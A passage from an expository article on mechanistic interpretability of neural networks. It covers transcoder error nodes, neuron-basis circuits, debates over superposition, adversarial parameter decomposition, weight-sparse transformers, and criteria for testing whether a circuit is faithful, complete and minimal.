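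The transcoder never reproduces the MLP layers exactly, so the graph also has *error nodes*. Each one represents the difference between a layer's real output and the transcoder's approximation on one token. Adding these differences back restores the real output, but an error node has no description and no incoming edges, so an explanation can't be traced back past it.

These gaps compound over several steps. Suppose features account for 80 per cent of what goes into the answer, the words of the prompt account for 80 per cent of what goes into those features, and error nodes supply the rest each time. Then only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. Anthropic's researchers give their graphs a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to each node has an explanation, and a replacement score, which measures how much of the influence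 runs from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, without correcting for its errors. The resulting model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why a head attended to particular words.

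### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers put up with the errors partly because they believed that a circuit made of neurons would be far too large to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, a model should rank "like" above "likes" as the next word. They scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by how much it contributed to the correct ranking, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average values. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it.

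About 100 of roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. A circuit of about 200 almost fully reproduced the model's preference when everything else was ablated, and ablating the circuit almost eliminated that preference. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons favoured learned features over neurons, and Arora and colleagues trace this partly to which numbers were compared. An MLP layer computes each neuron's activation, then mixes the activations to make its output. Earlier work had compared learned features with individual numbers in that output. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the network's non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the computation to line up with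 individual neurons but not with individual numbers in the output.

The other choice was how to score neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by moving its activation in small steps between two values, but the estimates are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced each non-linear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input, then traced contributions back through the network in a single pass. This closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

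They also repeated the question about cities, states and capitals. In another version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small groups of neurons that linked a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. They got a result that resembled the Anthropic graph without training a transcoder.

Choosing between two verb forms is a narrow task, and a model might use many more than 100 neurons for most other tasks. A small circuit could also consist of neurons nobody understands. If each of the 100 neurons in the verb circuit has five unrelated meanings elsewhere, researchers can say what each neuron does for verbs but cannot write a general entry for it.

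### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and the curve detectors, now argues that most neurons do have a general description. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he blames the mess in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in the network's design, and says weak tools made it look worse than it was. After making ordinary design improvements, without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost none easy to interpret.

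In the essay, Cammarata also takes back one of the main pieces of evidence for superposition, the circuit in *Zoom In* that spreads a car signal into dog neurons. The team had assumed that later neurons could recover "car" from the combined signal, but he reports that none of them does. He says it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

A Chinese trade-press article, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, gives a fuller account of the car circuit. After tracing and ablating the connections, Cammarata's team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. These include cars seen from the front, so it makes sense that the car detector excites them. The signal then continues to later neurons for both cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because the training photographs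 contain far more dogs than cars, and images generated to excite the neurons as much as possible therefore tended to show dogs.

According to 雷峰网, the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars likewise responds to a single property, the V shape, which also appears in the pointed faces of foxes and the spray from a fireboat. Round shapes inhibit it. Few people would have guessed "V shape" from a list of cats and cars.

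Cammarata's general explanation for neurons like these is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each close to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated, but each step is reasonable. An entry for such a neuron could include this history as well as the list of things it responds to.

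People can easily find a link between two things after the fact, and an explanation that allows several steps could connect almost anything. The "iy" example is better than a guess because Cammarata has followed neurons through training and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot before training produces it, or to see whether people can tell real histories from invented ones.

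He also tried to induce superposition. According to 雷峰网, he cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which contains the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten remaining neurons covered a broader category rather than an arbitrary mixture, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors.

The superposition hypothesis does not quite predict that a network always packs unrelated things together when it runs short of neurons, which is the idea this result counts against. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features shared space, and curves are common. Superposition would be more likely among rare items, such as the thousands of obscure facts a language model has learned, and an experiment on an early layer of an image network cannot show whether it happens there.

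### The 90 per cent estimate

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such models can have positive or negative activations and may respond to different things in each direction, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a *pole*. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The share of neurons in which both poles have one main job would be lower, at about 81 per cent if the exceptions fell at random.

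Earlier results were very different. In Cammarata's own 2023 project at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In Bricken's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. Models and tools have improved since, but the standard has also changed. A neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" might have failed the earlier tests, but Cammarata would count "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy".

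He is open about how much the figure depends on how weak a response has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated until he noticed that the next word was often "boat", which his tool had missed because it checked only earlier words. He examined small samples more closely and, judging by the neurons' strong responses, estimated that about 97 per cent were free of arbitrary mixtures. He had removed the overall score from a draft, but restored it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

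Ignoring weak responses seems reasonable if they have little effect. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of one model's expert-neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides further support by examining what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still pass this test while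 adding unrelated concepts in different contexts, so the result makes a neuron easier to interpret in a particular context but does not guarantee that its catalogue entry will be short.

### What the critics dispute

*MIT Technology Review* collected several responses to the essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He does not regard them as a full solution, and he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons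 matter.

Potts's first complaint was fair in October, since Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis. It is weaker after the November studies by Tigges and by Shone and Dunlap, but neither study answers his second complaint. Even if 90 per cent of poles do have one main job, researchers would have several hundred thousand readable entries and would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce any particular answer.

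Many neurons combine on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, an average of about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at the layer they covered. The comparison is only rough, because the figures come from different models and the autoencoders reproduced their layer much less accurately. Still, it suggests that people who accept the errors of a learned dictionary get a much shorter account of each token.

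These counts are consistent with Arora's circuits of 100 neurons, because choosing between "like" and "likes" depends on one distinction, whereas predicting ordinary text well requires getting many things slightly right at once. The counts don't show whether 90 per cent of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next in a labelling study.

### What a list of neurons leaves out

Even a perfect list of neurons would describe only the MLP layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, all 459,000 neurons and the attention heads write to the same 4,096 numbers. She doubts that the neurons are in superposition, partly because interference at every stage would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata's view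 of neurons is compatible with the view, held by people who train autoencoders on the residual stream, that the stream needs to be decomposed.

The choice may therefore differ from one part of the network to another. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says he expects this. He considers MLP layers fairly tractable already. For the residual stream, he would use a method that finds multidimensional features, and for attention he favours splitting up the network's weights instead of its activations.

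## Accounting for every weight

For attention, Balsam favours splitting up the weights themselves, an approach known as *parameter decomposition*. It divides a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, so nothing is left out, and any selection of the pieces can run as a network of the same design. A transcoder instead substitutes a different kind of layer, which can reach the right outputs through steps that the network never performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy logic network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

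The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), stored each piece as a set of weights as large as the whole network, which takes too much memory for anything but tiny networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) used much smaller pieces and tested them with random ablations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. They used the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to split up a small but complete language model.

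### How VPD splits a network

A weight matrix is the grid of weights that turns one list of activations into another. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a *subcomponent*. It multiplies the incoming activations by the weights in the list v, adds up the results to get a single number, and outputs the list u scaled by that number. A subcomponent therefore reads one direction and writes one direction, which makes it a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents don't cover. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

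Only a few subcomponents should matter on any one token. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates the *causal importance* g of each one at each token. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay, while removing all or part of one with g = 0 should not change the model's output. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

To check these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m and runs the model again:

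m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be absent, intact or anything in between. VPD chooses r in two ways, at random and with an optimiser called the *adversary*, which adjusts the values of r step by step to make the output as different as possible from the original model's.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

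| Loss term | What it penalises | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when the adversary chooses r | Making unimportant subcomponents removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random | Keeping the average case accurate, and preventing training from stalling early on |
| Importance minimality | The total of all the importances, each raised to a power p | Using few subcomponents on each token |
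| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | Separating unrelated jobs that share a subcomponent |
| Size of the remainder | The squared weights in Δ | Keeping computation out of the remainder |

The frequency term is needed because importance minimality does not favor splitting a subcomponent that does one job on some tokens and an unrelated job on others. For a subcomponent that matters on n tokens, the frequency term is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one subcomponent that matters on 100 tokens, but totals about 567 for two that matter on 50 tokens each, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the penalty.

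### A worked example

Suppose a matrix has two inputs, "fur" and "wheels", and two outputs, "dog" and "car":

dog = 2 × fur

car = 3 × wheels

There are many ways to write this matrix as two subcomponents. Here are two of them:

| | Subcomponent 1 | Subcomponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | Adds 2 × fur to dog | Adds 3 × wheels to car |
| Split B | Adds 2 × (fur + wheels) to dog | Adds −2 × wheels to dog and 3 × wheels to car |

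Both splits add up to the matrix exactly, so both have a remainder of zero. On a photograph with fur = 1 and wheels = 0, only subcomponent 1 does anything in either split, and the output is correct. On a photograph with fur = 0 and wheels = 1, split A needs only subcomponent 2. Split B needs both, because subcomponent 1 wrongly adds 2 to "dog" and subcomponent 2 subtracts it. If the two photographs are equally common, split A uses an average of 1 subcomponent per photograph and split B uses 1.5, so importance minimality favours split A.

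Giving subcomponent 1 an importance of 0 on the wheels photograph could lower split B's score. The mask for subcomponent 1 would then be r, and the output for "dog" would be 2r − 2 instead of 0. The error is 0 if r is 1, but random values of r give an average squared error of 4/3, and the adversary sets r to 0 to get a squared error of 4. The same change causes no error in split A, because subcomponent 1 reads only fur there and the photograph has none.

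### What it found in a small language model

Bushnaq's team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and then applied VPD to it. They split all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. They did not split the table that converts tokens into activations and back, which holds the rest, so "every weight" here means every weight in the layers.

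Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were in use after training. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero, or about 2 per cent of those in use. The list of subcomponents in use is shorter than a list of the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though it also covers attention.

Removing only the remainder raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Randomly ablating the unimportant subcomponents raised it to 2.84, and removing all of them raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. That is a large drop in quality, but every layer was simplified at once. When other researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the equivalent figure was about 10 per cent, although comparing such different models is risky.

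The adversary did much more damage, and the longer it searched, the worse it got. The table gives the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the ablated model did worse than guessing uniformly at random, although the adversary had full control only over subcomponents marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160.

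Another drawback for a catalogue is that the estimates of importance come from a network that nobody has explained. That network has eight layers, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it examines. It also reads the whole text, including the tokens that come after the one being assessed. A catalogue entry can list examples of where a subcomponent matters, but the exact rule is inside this larger network.

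### Attention that spans several heads

The attention layers gave the most novel results. An attention head sets how much attention each earlier token gets by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from the earlier one. In the model's second attention layer, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the token just before the current one, so researchers would normally label it a "previous-token head". Using VPD, the team found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens in several of the layer's six heads. When the team removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of those heads. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

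The same query subcomponent also pairs with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. In several heads, including the previous-token head, this pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at distances that vary by head. A catalogue with one entry per head would repeat the same mechanism across entries and combine different mechanisms within an entry.

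Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", which could help the model recognise phrases such as "it is likely". The pair often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. A natural label for the pair, "detects *it is*", would leave out how often it makes this mistake.

### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This was partly because VPD learns to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to match each layer's activations. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer consistently did better.

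But the retrained transcoders worked well only under the conditions in which they had been trained. Some were trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations, and the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18 under those conditions. When each layer instead received the imperfect output of the transcoders before it, the increase was about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. The transcoders probably did worse outside their training conditions because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improves the final output without reproducing what each layer does.

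VPD may also solve the problem of a list with no natural end. The team repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one that gave 9,972). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Splitting a broad subcomponent into narrow ones has no benefit in VPD because a masked subcomponent can be switched back on at any strength. If ten narrow subcomponents replaced one broad one, and only one of the ten was marked as important at a time, the other nine would often be partly switched on and would distort the output.

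Even when the number of entries is stable, the entries themselves may differ between runs. The team ran VPD several times with different random starting points and looked for the closest match to each subcomponent in the other runs. The average match was about 0.5 for both the directions read and the directions written, where 1 means identical. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt there is a single correct decomposition and suggest many may be equally good, much as several circuits gave the right answer in the six-part XOR network.

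### Why removing everything else is too easy a test

The usual way to check a circuit is to remove everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. In the XOR network, v₁ passes this test by itself, but restoring v₂ without v₃ makes the output wrong. Only circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ keep the output correct no matter which of the components outside them are restored.

Random ablation would soon expose v₁, but it can miss problems in a larger network. A network might have 100 parts outside a circuit, half of which raise the score of some answer by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by 0.1 each. Their effects cancel, so removing all of them leaves the score unchanged. Removing a random subset typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the parts that lower the score raises it by 5.

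The team saw the same thing in its language model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. The researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, first with adversarial ablation and then without it:

| | Found with the adversary | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the circuit | 150 | 6 |
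| Probability of "her" with the rest removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| With the rest randomly ablated | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| With the rest adversarially ablated | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two recognise "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. Together, the six give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. The small circuit shows one way to produce "her", but it leaves out whatever the model uses to weigh up other words.

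In a second example, which is harder to explain away, the model is given "< u , v" and predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant subcomponents of one attention layer from the full model cuts this to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But removing them from the 158-part circuit for this prediction, with everything outside the circuit also removed as usual, left the probability of ">" at about 1. The damage showed only under adversarial ablation, which cut the probability to 0.021.

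Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits are probably incomplete, because the methods that found them don't test them adversarially. They did not test those circuits themselves but inferred this from a few prompts in one small model. The inference is reasonable, since neither the XOR network nor the 100-part example depends on VPD. The problem also matters more for a catalogue than for a study of one behaviour. If the subcomponents marked as unimportant can be present or absent in any combination, the circuits for two texts can run together and still give the right output on both. Without that guarantee, a catalogue could contain a made-up circuit for every text in the training data, each giving the right output when run alone, and none of them would show how the network works.

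The adversarial test can also be too strict. If the 100 small parts were interference from features in superposition, most people would call them unimportant, but an adversary could still line them up to change the answer. When measuring robustness, the team makes the adversary use the same values of r on a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults rather than exploit the noise in one text. They do not know how much robustness is enough. Under attack, even the 150-part circuit for "her" gave the answer a probability below the full model's, and they do not claim to understand all of that circuit.

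### From subcomponents to mechanisms

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism usually needs several. The circuit for "her" runs through matrices in three of the model's four layers. Someone who wants a list of mechanisms therefore has to group the subcomponents, and VPD's way of doing this is to put together those that tend to matter on the same tokens. It looks for the grouping that takes the fewest bits to describe. Each time a group matters, the cost is

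log₂(number of groups) + α × (number of subcomponents in the group)

where α is a constant that researchers choose. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 1. Two single subcomponents that each matter on 100 tokens take 2 × 100 × 11 = 2,200 bits to describe separately. If they share 90 of those tokens, a merged group would matter on 110 tokens and need only 110 × 12 = 1,320 bits, so merging them is worthwhile. If they share only 10, the merged group would matter on 190 tokens and need 190 × 12 = 2,280 bits, so they should stay separate.

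Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared grouping by shared tokens with alternatives based on how subcomponents affect the output. In 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, grouping by shared tokens scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The main alternative scored about 0. On a different benchmark, with mechanisms that Mayner had planted, grouping by shared tokens did no better than chance. The correct grouping for the 67-million-parameter model is unknown, but grouping by shared tokens preserved the model's predictions better than the alternatives did.

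Grouping by shared tokens can also miss subcomponents that work together. The query and key subcomponents of an induction head, for example, may never matter on the same token, so the method would have no basis for grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis because they found most individual subcomponents easy enough to interpret.

Some subcomponents are hard to label because they do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the number they read is positive or negative. One of the six in the "her" circuit responds to women's names but also to various other contexts, some of them scientific. The graphs that connect subcomponents record only how strongly one influences another on a particular text. Nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph, so even a fully labelled one would not explain how the parts compute the answer.

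### Results on larger models

Bushnaq's model is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. To measure how easy the subcomponents were to interpret, they gave a language model five pieces of text, four in which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time:

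| Model | VPD | Cao's method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models, and removing its subcomponents gave edits no more precise than random ones. In the original work, VPD had done about as well as ordinary transcoders on a similar test once the team ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried that threshold too, but VPD still did poorly on the larger models.

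A rival team did these runs, and VPD needs careful tuning. Its developers list six settings that usually have to change for each new model. The rival team also split one matrix at a time, which is not how the developers used VPD. The result therefore does not prove that VPD fails at scale, but no one has published a success at that scale.

Cao's method ties each subcomponent to a feature in the activations, so that the two are always active together. It also trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which gives a more direct signal than the final output of a deep model. But its training doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to the original weights or to survive adversarial ablation. When Cao and colleagues added VPD's losses for those purposes to a related method, the results generally got worse. The method also produces a long list, with 442,368 subcomponents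 for GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons. For now, researchers can have a strict account of a small model's weights or a more readable but looser account of a larger model's weights.

### Training a network that is easier to catalogue

Another approach is to build a network whose weights don't need to be split. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

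Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 9 connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the network in total, so the researchers think someone could have traced it without knowing the task.

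Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket when it should close two, and the complete model made this mistake. Few entries in any catalogue have led to a similar prediction about untested inputs.

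Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. In the comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the developers describes having to train a special model as a downside that the team accepts because the circuits come out so clean.

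To learn about models that people actually use, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind of quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but the evidence is early and comes from only two tasks in a four-layer model.

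Even clean circuits may not be the ones the network uses. Gao and colleagues checked theirs by setting everything else to its average value, and by confirming that the full model did badly without the circuit. They accept that using average values is an imperfect test. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. A related weakness is that a part can do one thing in a chosen task and something else elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by using language models to interpret single weights across all of the training text.

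## Testing whether a listed circuit is right

A circuit can give the right answers when run alone and still leave out parts that the network uses, as the six-part circuit for "her" did. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out three criteria that together make a stricter test, and applied them to a circuit they had found in GPT-2 small. Researchers still use versions of all three.

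### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Call the whole network M and the circuit C. F(M) is the network's average score on the task, and F(C) is the average score after researchers ablate everything outside C. The symbol ∖ means "without", so F(M ∖ K) is the network's score without the parts in some set K. The criteria are:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(M ∖ K) − F(C ∖ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C

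minimality: for every part v in C, there is some set K of other parts in C for which |F(C ∖ K) − F(C ∖ (K and v))| is large

Completeness requires the circuit and the network to behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. When nothing is removed (K is empty), the formula is the same as the one for faithfulness, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

Suppose a network has two neurons, a and b, that both fire whenever a photograph contains a dog. The network outputs 1 if at least one of them fires. Its score is the average output on photographs of dogs, which is 1. Here is how two possible circuits do:

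| | Circuit with a only | Circuit with a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness gap when K is a | 1, because the circuit fails and the network still has b | 0, because both still have b |
| Effect of removing a from the circuit | 1 | 0, or 1 if b is already missing |
| Result | Faithful and minimal, but incomplete | Passes all three |

Someone who trusted the shorter entry and disabled a to stop the network from recognising dogs would find that nothing had changed. The last comparison also shows why minimality allows other parts to be removed first. Otherwise, neither neuron in the second circuit would count as needed, since each can always replace the other.

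Because F is an average, errors can cancel. A circuit whose score is 2 too high on half the examples and 2 too low on the rest has a faithfulness gap of zero, even though it is wrong on every example.

### The indirect-object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built thousands of such sentences from 15 templates. They scored the model by its *logit difference*, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

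A person could do this task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and writing down the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does much the same, using 26 attention heads in seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
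| Induction heads | Use that information to find the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the end of the text, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

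The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that used the same template but contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar of the sentence. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, so the faithfulness gap was 0.46 and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

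The tests of the 26-head circuit left every MLP layer intact. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are the attention part of a larger mechanism that nobody has fully described.

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, called backup heads, started copying the name. They added the eight strongest to the circuit. Four of these behave much like name movers even when nothing is ablated, while the others normally do different things, such as tracking the subject of a clause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

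"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model's average performance better than the full circuit did. But removing a whole group of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit often broke the circuit and not the model. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the less complete one.

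The full circuit also failed the completeness test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers sampled some. Removing random subsets or whole groups produced small gaps. They then built subsets one step at a time, always choosing the removal that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and made no obvious sense. On this test the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one. Adversarial ablation also searches for the worst case, but among the parts outside a circuit.

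All the heads passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low enough that some passed despite changing the score by only about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit by using it to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of adding a sentence about Mary without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

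### What later work changed

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what other researchers have since learned about this circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found systematic failures on some ordinary inputs, failures that its average score had hidden. Franco and others (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families by sentence template. They also found that a name mover head can receive quite different internal signals in different templates and still do its usual job. McGrath and others (2023) found the backup behaviour more widely and named it the *Hydra effect*.

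Tigges and others (2024) followed the task through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that the algorithm remained stable while the heads that carried it out changed. An entry's description of the algorithm, such as "discards the repeated name and copies the other", may therefore apply to many templates and models even if the entry's list of heads does not.

### How the ablation changes the score

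An ablation score depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists zero, an average, the part's value on another input (often called *resampling*), and its value in a run with random noise added to the input.

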